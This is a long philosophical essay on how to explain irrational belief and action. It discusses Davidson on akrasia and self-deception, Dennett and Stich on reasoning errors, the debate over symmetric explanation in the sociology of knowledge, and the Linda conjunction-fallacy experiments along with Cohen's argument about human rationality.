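In *How Genuine is the Paradox of Irrationality?*, Zheng raises a sceptic's fair question about how anyone can explain something *too* well. The sceptic thinks we should simply look for the most coherent explanation we can find. Zheng answers that interpreting a person involves both describing a mind and judging it by norms, and that these tasks conflict when someone behaves irrationally. The sceptic still has a point, because a geologist can explain a landslip in any amount of detail without making it look reasonable. The danger of explaining too well therefore affects only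 explanations that work by showing an action to be reasonable. Davidson's solution is to add another kind of explanation, which cites the agent's attitudes without presenting them as good reasons for what they caused.

### The man who returned to the park

Davidson develops his solution with a case borrowed from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch in the path. He thinks it might endanger other people, so he throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and still be a danger. He gets off the tram, returns to the park and puts the branch back where he found it.

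We might wonder why he thinks the branch is safer on the path, but he has a reason for each thing he does. He wants to protect passers-by, and he believes the branch threatens them where it is.

Davidson then adds a detail. The man also thinks about the time and trouble of going back, and judges that they outweigh the danger from the branch. He goes back anyway, which makes his return a case of akrasia. *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* quotes Davidson's definition, which has three conditions. Someone who does *x* acts akratically if and only if:

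- he does *x* intentionally;
- he believes that he could do something else, *y*, instead;
- he judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *y* than *x*.

Philosophers have often explained apparent cases of akrasia by denying that all three conditions hold. Socrates, in Plato's account, says that nobody willingly acts against what he knows to be best, so the man cannot know that he should stay on the tram. Davidson calls this the Plato Principle. On what he calls the Medea Principle, after the mother who begs her own hand not to kill her children, an alien passion overwhelms the agent's will, in which case the man does not return to the park intentionally. Aristotle suggested that the agent temporarily becomes unaware of part of what he knows, so the man does not realize, as he gets off the tram, that staying on would be better.

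There are other ways to redescribe the case. *multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) mentions that someone might be acting against what *other* people think best, or against what he himself thought best a moment earlier. According to *Akrasia and Irrationality*, people who sincerely say that an action would be best may be confused or self-deceived, or may change their minds. If the man mutters "this is silly" as he steps off the tram, his words are good evidence of what he thinks then, but they do not prove that he still thinks it when he reaches the hedge.

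These possibilities make it hard to be sure that any particular action is akratic. But Davidson needs only one real case, and it would be surprising if there were none. People often seem to know exactly what they are doing when they take another biscuit or stay up too late. To rule out akrasia, a philosopher would need an argument that people's intentional actions always match their judgement, not just a way to redescribe each apparent exception.

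### A cause that is not a reason

It was not irrational for the man to have reasons both for and against returning to the park. Davidson gives the example of someone who has promised to be in Addis Ababa and in Bora Bora on the same day. This person has a reason to make each journey and can recognise both reasons without contradicting himself. We can also easily explain why the man went back to the park, since he wanted to remove a danger. We still need to explain why he did not stay on the tram, given that he judged it better to do so.

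Davidson answers that the man's desire to move the branch influenced him twice. It was one of the considerations he weighed, and he found it the weaker one. It then led him to ignore his principle that one should act on what one judges best, all things considered. Davidson calls this the principle of continence. The desire gave the man a motive for ignoring the principle but no reason to think it mistaken. Similarly, a cyclist who is late for work has a motive for riding through a red light, but her lateness is not an objection to the rule that cyclists should stop.

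If the man did not accept the principle of continence, his action would be easier to explain. We could say he cared more about the branch than about doing what he judged best. But Davidson argues in a later essay, "Incoherence and Irrationality", that nobody who has beliefs and intentions can lack this principle entirely. Accepting it is largely a matter of thinking and acting in line with it, and we could not make sense of someone who never did so.

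Davidson gives wishful thinking as a simpler example of the same pattern. A young man very much wants to have shapely calves, and this leads him to believe that he has them. The belief gives him pleasure, so he has a reason to want to believe it. But neither the pleasure nor the desire that causes his belief is a reason to think it true.

On this basis, Davidson describes many kinds of irrationality as cases in which one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. The cause has to be mental. If a blow to the head had made the young man believe that his calves were shapely, the blow would not be a reason for the belief, not even a bad one. A desire, however, has a content that we can compare with the content of the belief.

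However, this pattern can also occur when nobody is being irrational. Davidson imagines someone who remembers a name by humming a tune. The tune brings the name to mind but is no reason to think the name is right. A more important case is someone who disapproves of one of her own desires and works to get rid of it. A person who is ashamed of her envy might train herself to stop wanting what her neighbours have. Her shame doesn't show that their possessions are unattractive, but Davidson regards this kind of self-criticism as admirable. His description therefore shows what form an explanation of irrationality can take, but we need something more to decide whether a person is irrational.

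Davidson's most detailed example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and is about to take it again. His instructor has been discouraging, but Carlos knows the examiner personally and has faith in his own charm. He recognises that his evidence, taken together, suggests that he will fail. This thought is painful, which gives him a reason to make himself believe that he will pass. He does so by dwelling on the hopeful evidence and perhaps looking for more.

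So far, everything Carlos does makes sense as a way of avoiding pain. According to Davidson, Carlos's irrational step is to set aside the requirement of total evidence, the principle that we should believe whatever is best supported by all our evidence. His wish to avoid an unwelcome conclusion causes him to set the requirement aside but doesn't justify doing so.

The philosopher David Pears thought that self-deceivers must hide from themselves how they came by their beliefs. Davidson replies that if Carlos did this, he would have deceived himself but might end up with beliefs that fitted together. He is in an irrational state only as long as he still recognises that he will probably fail. Davidson thinks that this recognition also keeps the self-deception going, since a man who had forgotten the bad news would not need to keep reassuring himself.

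### The divided mind

Davidson still has to explain how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. He points out that this often happens between two people. I might grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden. You see the flower, want a closer look and come in. My desire caused yours without being your reason for coming in, and you may not even have known what I wanted. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person if parts of the mind are somewhat independent of each other.

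Davidson took this idea from Freud but made it much less specific. He does not say how many parts the mind has, how long they last, or whether any of them is unconscious. A part is a group of attitudes that fit together better than the person's attitudes do as a whole, and a boundary separates two attitudes when one causes the other without being a reason for it. In the park example, one part contains the judgement that it would be better to stay on the tram, along with the thoughts that support it. Another contains the intention to go back and the fear for passers-by. The parts can share most of their contents, and Davidson does not think of them as little people inside the man's head.

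A divided mind seems to fit badly with Davidson's view that each attitude depends for its content on many others. 太田 (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか?* ("How are irrational beliefs explained?"), argues that the two ideas are inconsistent, and that we can explain irrational beliefs more simply by the motives behind them. Davidson accepts the tension but regards it as a matter of degree. Carlos's belief that he will pass and his belief that he will fail contradict each other only if they concern the same test, so both must belong to the same large network of beliefs about driving and examiners, and the parts of his mind must overlap. This answers the charge of inconsistency but makes the division less informative, because if the two beliefs depend on nearly all the same other beliefs, we still need to know what keeps them apart.

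Heil (1989), in *Minds divided*, objects that the theory is needlessly complicated. Suppose a man insults Wayne although he judges that he should not. Heil thinks we can explain this by saying that the desire to insult Wayne moved him strongly even though he ranked it low when he considered what to do. How highly we rank a desire does not always match how strongly it moves us. The insult is irrational because it goes against his considered judgement, and we can say all this without supposing that his mind is divided.

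Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replies that Heil has described akrasia without dealing with the problem it raises. The person who insults Wayne accepts the principle of continence, but his intention contradicts it. Amen argues that if both attitudes were active in an undivided mind, we would have to say that the person believed an open contradiction, which Davidson thinks nobody can do. If we instead place the principle in one part of the mind and the intention in another, we can ascribe both to him without ascribing their combination.

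Heil also concludes that, in Davidson's theory, the cause of the intention would have to include the agent's better judgement and the principle of continence. Amen reasonably finds it strange that a principle should help to cause an intention that violates it. In Amen's own version, the desire to insult Wayne lies on one side of the boundary and the intention on the other, so the desire produces the intention by brute causation.

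This version also has a problem, because if the desire is not a reason for the intention, the insult cannot be explained by the agent's reasons, and it is hard to see why it counts as an intentional action. Davidson says that the akratic action has its own supporting reasons, which suggests that the desire and the intention are on the same side of the boundary. The principle of continence, which the desire causes the agent to ignore, would then be on the other side.

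Heil has the better explanation of what happened. We can check whether a desire is stronger than someone's assessment of it, for example by seeing whether he keeps giving in to it and later regrets it. We have no such check on Davidson's boundaries, because he defines them by the failures of reason they are supposed to explain. Davidson more or less admits this when he calls the boundaries "conceptual aids" and says he did not intend them to reveal how self-deception comes about. They are meant to show that we can describe an irrational person without contradicting ourselves. Whether we need them for this depends on whether akrasia involves a contradiction.

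### Irrationality and inconsistency

Davidson holds that all genuine irrationality involves inconsistency, though he concedes that this may require "a degree of verbal legislation". Critics object that his view leaves out much that people ordinarily and reasonably call irrational. Akrasia itself does not fit his view easily, because the judgement and the intention of the man in the park do not seem to be the sort of things that can contradict each other.

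To find a contradiction, Davidson first treats an intention as a kind of judgement. In returning to the park, the man judges that returning is better. His considered judgement was that returning is worse *in the light of all his reasons*. Davidson thinks these two judgements are consistent, because the considered judgement is conditional on a body of reasons. Similarly, we can say without contradiction that rain is unlikely given the forecast and that it will rain. *Davidson on Actions*, a dissertation that defends Davidson's theory, argues that akrasia is possible as a failure in reasoning because the conditional judgement does not imply the unconditional one.

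The principle of continence is supposed to close the gap by requiring the man to judge, without qualification, that it is better to stay on the tram. That judgement would contradict his intention, but he has not made it. His fault is that he does not judge as he should, and there is no contradiction between "I ought to judge that staying is better" and "I judge that returning is better".

An akratic person would contradict himself if he accepted the principle as the factual claim that whatever all one's reasons favour really is better. But someone who thinks his reasons might be misleading would not accept that claim, and he could still be akratic. So akrasia need not involve a contradiction, which greatly weakens Amen's main argument for dividing the mind.

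Irrational fears raise a similar problem. A man who knows the spider in his bath is harmless may still be terrified of it. His fear does not fit what he believes, and he may say so. But he holds contradictory beliefs only if being afraid of something includes judging that it is dangerous. Davidson discusses someone who is ashamed of not being six feet tall, and explains her irrationality as a conflict among beliefs. On his account, she can be ashamed only of something she thinks is her fault, but she also knows her height is not her fault. This may be right about shame, but it is less plausible that everyone who fears a spider secretly believes it will hurt them.

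Davidson also considers someone who agrees that death by hemlock has been painful in every known case, but does not expect the next case to be the same. He says she is not necessarily irrational, because she might have unusual standards of inductive reasoning. Many philosophers would say that she responds badly to her evidence, and that having bad standards makes matters worse. Davidson can reply that anyone who thinks at all must usually generalise from evidence, so she has departed from her own standards after all. But then "inconsistent" means little more than "in breach of a standard that all thinkers share", and much can be inconsistent in this sense without containing a contradiction.

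It seems better to say that someone can be incoherent without being inconsistent. Her attitudes may not fit together because an intention conflicts with a judgement, or a fear with a belief. We then don't need to look for a contradiction in every case of irrationality, and we can still keep Davidson's insight that a desire may cause us to ignore a principle without giving us a reason to reject it.

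### Dennett and the lemonade seller

The man in the park and Carlos both have a motive for going wrong. The man wants to move the branch, and Carlos wants to avoid a painful thought. But many errors, such as mistakes in arithmetic, are not in anyone's interest. To explain these, Dennett would have us temporarily stop treating the person as a rational agent and look at how the person works.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, introduces Dennett's theory with the example of a chess-playing computer. Dennett says that we can predict its moves from three "stances":

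- From the **physical stance**, we use the laws of nature and the state of the machine's parts.
- From the **design stance**, we use what we know about its program, and assume that it will work as designed.
- From the **intentional stance**, we work out what move would be reasonable given the computer's information, and assume that it will make that move.

The intentional stance is often the only practical one, since a machine can be too complicated for anyone to trace every current through it. When we apply it to people, we suppose that they have the beliefs they ought to have, given their senses, needs and histories, and that they will act rationally on them. Dennett makes no claim about the inner workings. He imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's program closely models how Mary thinks, and Sally's reaches the same results by another method.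 We can predict both robots' actions equally well by ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to them. But Dennett adds that Sally may differ from Mary in her delays and errors, which suggests that we have to know something about the program to explain an error.

Stich tested this view with the example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back 11 cents instead of 13. We would have predicted the right change from the intentional stance. Stich objects that ordinary people can describe and explain what the boy did, but a theory that assumes he is rational cannot.

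Dennett answered in "Making Sense of Ourselves" that beliefs and desires still explain a lot about the boy. We expect him to be surprised and embarrassed when the customer points out the mistake, and to hand over two more cents, because he believes he gave the right change and does not want to cheat anyone. But Dennett doubts that any exact belief explains why he gave 11 cents. If we say he believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, we have to reconcile this with his knowing that 12 and 11 make 23. To find out why he went wrong, we need to turn to the design stance or the physical stance, and ask how he does subtraction or what distracted him. This fits Dennett's more general view, as Stich summarises it in a review, that beyond a certain point there is no fact about exactly what someone believes.

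Stich replies that ordinary psychology does explain such errors. The boy may have subtracted wrongly, thought that the lemonade cost 14 cents, or mistaken the coins in his hand for 13 cents. We could often find out which explanation is right. If he has the price wrong, he will probably charge the next customer 14 cents too. If he has misread the coins, he will notice when we ask him to count them.

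Stich seems right about errors that have a stable source like this. Dennett's view is more plausible when the boy knows the price, recognises the coins, answers "13" as soon as we ask for the sum, and has no idea what happened. If we call this a slip, we say only that something went wrong. To learn more, we would have to study attention and memory, and perhaps the brain.

Errors that come from following a wrong rule fall between these cases. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger. If he sells lemonade at 17 cents and receives a quarter, he will take 5 from 7 and 1 from 2, and hand over 12 cents instead of 8. His rule explains the amount exactly and lets us predict which other subtractions he will get wrong. Dennett could say we have found a fault in the child's program, and Stich could say we have given an ordinary psychological explanation. They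 would not disagree about much, since Stich proposes to keep explaining people by their beliefs and desires but to stop assuming that they are ideally rational.

### Different explanations for sound and unsound beliefs

Dennett explains the boy's successes by what it was reasonable for him to do, and his failure by how he works. Social scientists and historians have argued about whether explanations of success and failure should generally differ in this way.

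In *Economy and Society*, Max Weber recommends that sociologists explain both rational and irrational action by starting from an "ideal type" of rational action, a simplified picture of what people would do if they pursued their ends with clear heads. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, for example, they should first work out how investors would have acted without strong emotion. They can then attribute any difference between this and what investors actually did to emotion. Weber warns that this is only a method and does not imply that people mostly act rationally. His view is weaker than Davidson's, since he uses rationality as a baseline and does not claim that having attitudes requires it.

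Martin Hollis went further in *Models of Man* (1977), claiming that rational action is its own explanation. Once we see that an action was the rational thing to do, we know why the agent did it and have nothing more to ask. If it was not rational, we have to look for whatever interfered. Hollis later applied the same idea to beliefs, saying that true and rational beliefs need a different kind of explanation from false and irrational ones.

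In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan defends a related rule for historians of science, which he calls the arationality assumption. Sociologists of knowledge should explain a belief only if its rational merits do not. If a scientist accepted a theory because of strong evidence, we should cite the evidence, and if the evidence does not account for it, we may look to his social class or his ambitions. (Laudan calls beliefs "arational" if their merits do not explain them, even though the people who hold them are fully capable of reasoning.)

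David Bloor rejects this division of labour. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), he argues that sociologists should be symmetrical, explaining true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones, by the same types of cause. He thinks it is unscientific to look for causes only when we disapprove of a belief.

Suppose Anna and Bea both believe that the five o'clock train will be late. Anna has read a delay notice on the departure board. Bea has not seen the notice. She is still packing at ten to five and cannot bear the thought of missing the train. The train is in fact late.

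Weber's method works well here. A clear-headed traveller who had read the notice would expect a delay, and one who had seen only the timetable would not. Anna's belief is what we would expect, while Bea's departs from the model, and her wish accounts for the difference. But suppose that Bea *has* glanced at the notice, paid no attention to it, and believes that the train will be late only because she wants it to be. Her belief is the same as a clear-headed traveller's, so comparing their conclusions would not reveal anything wrong. To apply Weber's method properly, we have to ask how Bea reached her belief as well as what she believes.

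This version of the case also shows that a belief can have rational merits that do not explain why someone holds it. Laudan can accept this, because his rule concerns what explains the belief. But Hollis's pairs of "true and rational" and "false and irrational" are too crude. Bea's belief is true but irrational, and the traveller who trusted a misprinted timetable had a false but rational belief.

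Hollis is right that we are usually satisfied once we hear that Anna read the notice, whereas we may still wonder why Bea let a wish decide what she believed. But the notice does not explain Anna's belief just by being good evidence, since it would be equally good evidence for passengers who walked past without taking it in. Anna believes that the train will be late because she read the notice, understood it and trusts the railway. We leave these facts out because we take them for granted. If Anna were known for believing whatever suited her, we would be surprised that she had consulted the notice at all, and would want to know why.

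Some of these facts are social. Anna trusts the board because she grew up in a place where railways post accurate notices and people rely on them. Laudan could say that this explains how she came to have good evidence, and that the evidence still explains her belief. That seems correct, but it means sociologists have something to contribute even when a belief is perfectly rational.

Bloor's principle is convincing about truth. Both women are right that the train will be late, but that fact doesn't explain why either believes it, except in so far as the railway knew of the delay and Anna read its notice. The principle is harder to assess for rationality, because it is unclear what counts as the same type of cause. Both beliefs have psychological causes, and both depend on habits that the women learned from other people. But Anna would have changed her mind if the railway had announced that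 the train was on time, whereas Bea would have changed hers only if she had stopped needing it to be late, for example by finishing her packing. An explanation that ignored this difference would leave out what we most want to know about the two beliefs.

Bloor can accept the difference, since he does not claim that every belief has the same particular cause. We can say that Anna's belief depends on the notice, and Bea's on her wish, without calling either belief rational or irrational. Davidson would add that Bea's wish causes her belief but is not a reason for it. A sociologist or psychologist could test the claim about the cause, but we also need a standard of good evidence to say that her wish is no reason to expect a delay.

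## What justifies saying that someone has reasoned badly?

Anyone who says that a person has reasoned badly makes three claims:

- the person has certain beliefs or preferences;
- a certain standard applies to them;
- they break that standard.

Suppose an observer accuses the traveller of inconsistency because she told her sister that the train leaves at five and a friend that it leaves at six. She might reply that she was talking about two different trains, so she never had the beliefs that the observer ascribes to her. She might say that she was only guessing, and that nobody has to make all their guesses agree. Or she might point out that the line crosses a time zone boundary, so five o'clock on one side is six o'clock on the other.

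Psychologists who study errors in reasoning face the same three kinds of reply. Their longest argument about them concerns a fictional woman called Linda.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told their subjects that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The subjects then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Three of the statements were the point of the experiment:

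- (F) Linda is active in the feminist movement.
- (T) Linda is a bank teller.
- (T&F) Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Among students with no background in statistics, 89 per cent ranked T&F above T. So did 90 per cent of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school. Tversky and Kahneman then dropped the other statements and asked 142 undergraduates whether T or T&F was more probable, and 85 per cent chose T&F.

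These answers seem to break the conjunction rule, which is a law of probability:

P(T&F) ≤ P(T)

The rule holds because every bank teller either is or is not an active feminist. P(T) is therefore the sum of P(T&F) and P(T&not-F), and the second term cannot be negative. If three in every hundred women like Linda are feminist bank tellers, at least three in every hundred are bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman think their subjects judged each statement's probability by how well it matched the description, a shortcut they call the representativeness heuristic. When another group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, 85 per cent put F first, then T&F, then T. The average rankings for resemblance and for probability were almost identical. When the psychologists left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", nearly everyone obeyed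 the rule.

### What did the subjects believe?

Some subjects may have taken T to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, since the next statement on the list mentions feminism. They would then have been comparing P(T&F) with P(T and not-F), and the conjunction rule allows either to be larger. Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent this reading by rewording T to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. Of 75 subjects, 57 per cent still rated T&F as more probable.

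That wording may not have made the intended meaning of T clear. Dulany and Hilton (1991) asked 61 people who had just done the Linda problem how they had understood T. Thirty-two had ranked T&F above T, but only half of these had read T as the psychologists intended. By this count, 26 per cent of the group had clearly broken the rule.

This explanation works less well for the doctors whom Tversky and Kahneman tested. They asked internists to rank symptoms by how likely a woman with a blood clot in the lung was to have them, and reminded them that she could have several. On average, 91 per cent of the doctors' rankings put the combination of an unlikely symptom and a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. Of 62 doctors asked how they had understood the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of those the patient had, not the only one.

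Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, suspect that subjects interpret a different word, "probable", in a non-mathematical sense. In everyday speech, it can mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. They also draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. Linda's description is irrelevant to the mathematical comparison of T with T&F, because the conjunction rule gives the same answer whoever Linda is. A cooperative subject will therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant. A subject who settles on "plausible" can rank T&F above T without making any claim about mathematical probability.

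To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain the question to an imaginary person who did not know the German word for "probability". Fifteen students ranked T&F above T, and 12 of them gave no mathematical paraphrase. The most common paraphrase among all 18 was "possibility".

In another study, students first judged how typical Linda was of bank tellers or feminists. They had then already used the description, so it would have been odd for the next question to ask about typicality again. The share who broke the conjunction rule fell from 88 to 59 per cent. Among students who thought aloud, it fell from 82 to 27 per cent. Hertwig and Gigerenzer say they cannot explain this difference between the groups.

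Answers changed most when the psychologists asked about numbers of people. They described 200 women who were all like Linda, and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of the 20 students in one study broke the rule, and 3 of 23 did in another. When the psychologists kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller, 67 per cent broke it.

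### What survives the reinterpretation

The word "probable" cannot be the whole explanation, because people also break the conjunction rule when the question doesn't use that word. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves count "percentage" among the mathematical meanings of "probability". They also attribute about half of the improvement in the Linda problem to the fact that people asked about numbers have to estimate them, whereas people asked about probability usually only rank the statements.

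Bets avoid the word altogether. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students whether they would bet on T or on T&F for a chance to win $10, 56 per cent chose T&F, although a bet on T would win whenever a bet on T&F did. In another experiment, they described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which they would roll 20 times. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared on successive rolls. The choices included:

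- red, green, red, red, red;
- green, red, green, red, red, red.

The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green roll added in front, so it can never appear without the shorter one. But 65 per cent of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, apparently because it contains more green and so seems more typical of the die. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the students may have thought they were betting on how many reds and greens would come up, in any order, in which case the longer sequence would be about twice as likely to win. This is possible, but the students would have had to overlook that the question was about sequences.

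Later experimenters worded their bets more carefully. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, found that people made the error as often when betting as when judging probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, told people that both events had to happen for them to win, and still found many errors. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of more than thirty years of such work, accepts that misunderstandings inflated the original figures, but concludes that with careful wording and a suitable story, the error can still affect more than half of people's judgements.

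Hertwig and Gigerenzer have therefore shown that the original 85 or 90 per cent overstates how many people reasoned badly, because some of them were giving a sensible answer to a different question. But the doctors and the gamblers are much harder to excuse in this way.

The review also describes an experiment that helps to explain what such people are doing. Subjects read that a man has a degree in violin performance, then chose the most probable of three statements: he is an expert mountaineer, he is an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or he is an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. People think that mountaineers with violin degrees are more likely to own umbrellas than to give music lessons. But a violin degree is better *evidence* for the music lessons, because it raises the probability of giving lessons more than that of owning an umbrella. Of those who broke the conjunction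 rule, 83 per cent chose the music lessons. They seem to have judged correctly how strongly the evidence supported each addition, then mistaken this for the probability of the whole statement.

### Does the standard apply?

Someone might accept that the subjects thought T&F more probable than T, but deny that they reasoned badly. Hertwig and Gigerenzer mention statisticians who hold that probability theory applies only to repeated events. On this view, there is no mathematical probability that Linda, a single person, is a bank teller, so nobody can be wrong about it.

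Tversky and Kahneman reply that the conjunction rule does not depend on the standard theory of probability, since it also holds in several rival theories of uncertain belief. One reason to accept the rule is that someone who bets in line with beliefs that break it can lose money whatever happens. Suppose she thinks it 30 per cent likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller (T&F) and only 20 per cent likely that Linda is a bank teller (T). She should be willing to pay $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if T&F is true, and to sell for $2 a ticket that pays $10 if T is true. She is then $1 down before anyone finds out about Linda. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the bettor collects $10 and pays out $10, and stays $1 down. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, the bettor pays out $10 and collects nothing, and loses $11 in total. If Linda is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays and the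 bettor loses $1.

Crupi and Tentori (2016) mention this kind of reasoning, known as a Dutch book argument, among the traditional defences of the laws of probability. Another defence is that if someone's credences break those laws, some other set of credences would be closer to the truth however things turned out. Neither argument assumes that the event will be repeated. A critic may doubt that possible betting losses bear much on what it is rational to believe, but she would still have to explain how T&F could be a better bet than T.

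As with the traveller's two departure times, people can agree that two beliefs are incoherent while disagreeing about which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would want him to give up different beliefs, but they can both see that he should not hold the two together.

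### Did anyone break it?

Even if the standard applies, an observer can be wrong to think that someone has broken it. Most subjects in one of Tversky and Kahneman's earlier studies said that a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. This looks like a violation, because all physical education teachers are teachers. But people sometimes use "teacher" to mean someone who teaches in a classroom, just as they sometimes use "animal" to exclude insects. Tversky and Kahneman decided that they could not tell whether these subjects had made an error.

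A more serious problem arises when different people make the two judgements. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, giving an average of 0.14 per cent. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, giving an average of 0.47 per cent.

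The averages cannot both be right, but no single forecaster made both estimates, so each forecaster's own beliefs may have been consistent. Those who were asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of an invasion, and might have raised their estimates if they had.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words of a certain kind appear in 2,000 words of a novel. People asked only about words ending in "ing" gave an average of 425. Others, asked only about words with "n" as the sixth letter, gave an average of 212, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. When a third group answered both questions, the averages were 282 for "ing" and 457 for "n", and only 8 of 31 people gave the larger number to "ing". Comparing groups can therefore show that people tend to overlook possibilities, but showing that one person's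 judgements conflict requires both answers from that person.

### Cohen's argument

In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, argued that no experiment could show that ordinary people have a faulty ability to reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We find out which rules of reasoning are correct by starting from people's intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the rules that best systematise them.
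2. We find out which rules people have by starting from the same intuitions and systematising them in the same way.
3. So the rules that people have are the correct ones.

Cohen compares reasoning with grammar. Linguists learn the rules of English from what native speakers find acceptable, and it makes little sense to say that all native speakers have the wrong rules. Speakers make mistakes when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence, but linguists distinguish these performance errors from competence, meaning the rules the speakers have. Cohen thinks psychologists should treat errors in reasoning the same way. If an error is not a lapse of this kind, he would look for another explanation, such as a trick in the question, a lack of mathematical training, or a psychologist who has applied the wrong standard.

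*Rationality and reflective equilibrium* discusses a more developed version of the argument, which relies on reflective equilibrium. In this method, we adjust our general rules to fit our judgements about particular inferences, and our judgements to fit the rules, until the two agree. If this process determines both which rules are correct and which rules people have, the two sets of rules cannot differ.

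But people's rules and judgements can agree with each other even when they reason badly. Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett made this objection in 1980 using the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number on a die becomes more likely the longer it has failed to come up. Many people find this obvious in particular cases and would also accept it as a general rule. A nineteenth-century logic textbook taught it.

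Cohen could answer that such people would give up the rule if they thought harder about it. Perhaps they would, but then the correct rules depend on what people would accept after learning more, which may differ from the rules they have now. Stich also asks whose intuitions should count. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Collected Papers, Volume 2* links this question to his view that how people think may vary with their culture and education. If two groups have different rules of inference, each group's intuitions will support its own rules, and Cohen's argument would imply that both groups are right.

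In *Without Good Reason*, Stein also rejects the attempt to settle in advance whether people are rational, and concludes that the question is empirical. He points out that when we decide which rules of reasoning are correct, we may draw on mathematics, science and philosophy as well as intuitions about examples. Most people do not have all of this knowledge when they reason, so their competence may not match the rules we arrive at.

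The comparison with grammar fails for a similar reason. English is whatever its speakers speak, so nothing else could show that they are all wrong about it. But people reason to find out about things like trains, illnesses and dice, which are the same whatever rules people use.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, answers another argument meant to rule out widespread irrationality. According to this argument, natural selection favours creatures whose reasoning mostly leads to true beliefs. Stich describes rats that ate food with a distinctive flavour and then received enough radiation to make them ill. They avoided that flavour afterwards, even if the radiation came 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that rats in the wild usually fall ill for reasons unconnected with the taste of their food, so this habit would often mislead them. But it may still help them survive,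 since avoiding a harmless food is far less dangerous for a rat than eating a poisonous one.

### Performance errors and faulty competence

Cohen was right that an experiment can reveal an error without revealing a faulty rule. To tell whether the rule is faulty, we have to look at the error across many cases. A performance error should become less common when people have more time, fewer distractions or an easier format, and they should usually be able to correct it themselves. If someone has a faulty rule, her errors should follow a pattern, and she should be willing to defend them.

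Answers to the Linda problem show signs of both. Almost everyone gives consistent numbers when asked about 200 women, which suggests a performance error, since they evidently understand that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. But Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students two arguments. The first was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The second was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Sixty-five per cent found the second more convincing. These students had the rule in front of them, so they had not simply lost track of it.

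Tversky and Kahneman compare such students with young children who watch someone pour water from a short glass into a tall one. The children expect the amount of water to stay the same, but then judge from the height of the tall glass that it holds more. They know the principle but do not realise that it is decisive. Part of having a rule is knowing when it overrides other considerations, and someone can lack this knowledge while knowing everything else about the rule.

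We could say that the students have a correct rule but the description of Linda interferes with their use of it, or that their rule gives too much weight to resemblance. Both explanations predict the same answers to this question, and it may not matter much which we choose. But if a psychologist always chose the first, no error could count against people's competence, which is the same problem Wedgwood faces.

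### Tests that rely on the reasoner's own response

Tversky and Kahneman propose calling a judgement a fallacy only if most people who make it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. The advantage of this test is that psychologists don't have to impose a standard their subjects might reject. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the medical questions with 24 doctors, most seemed surprised and dismayed at their mistake and did not defend their answers. Most untrained students did not defend theirs either, although one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

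In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), the philosopher Alex Worsnip defines incoherence by how people are disposed to respond to their own attitudes. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who has all of them is disposed to revise at least one when they are fully in view. For the attitudes to be fully in view, the person must know that she has them and be thinking about them together, without deceiving herself.

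The traveller with two departure times fits Worsnip's test well. If we asked her to consider both beliefs at once, we would expect her to give one up or suspend judgement. If she calmly insisted on both, we would begin to doubt that she meant what she said. Worsnip can thus explain how people are able to have incoherent attitudes, since they often fail to consider them together. But someone can consider two beliefs together without noticing that they conflict, so his test works best for obvious conflicts and tells us less about a contradiction that takes a long proof to uncover.

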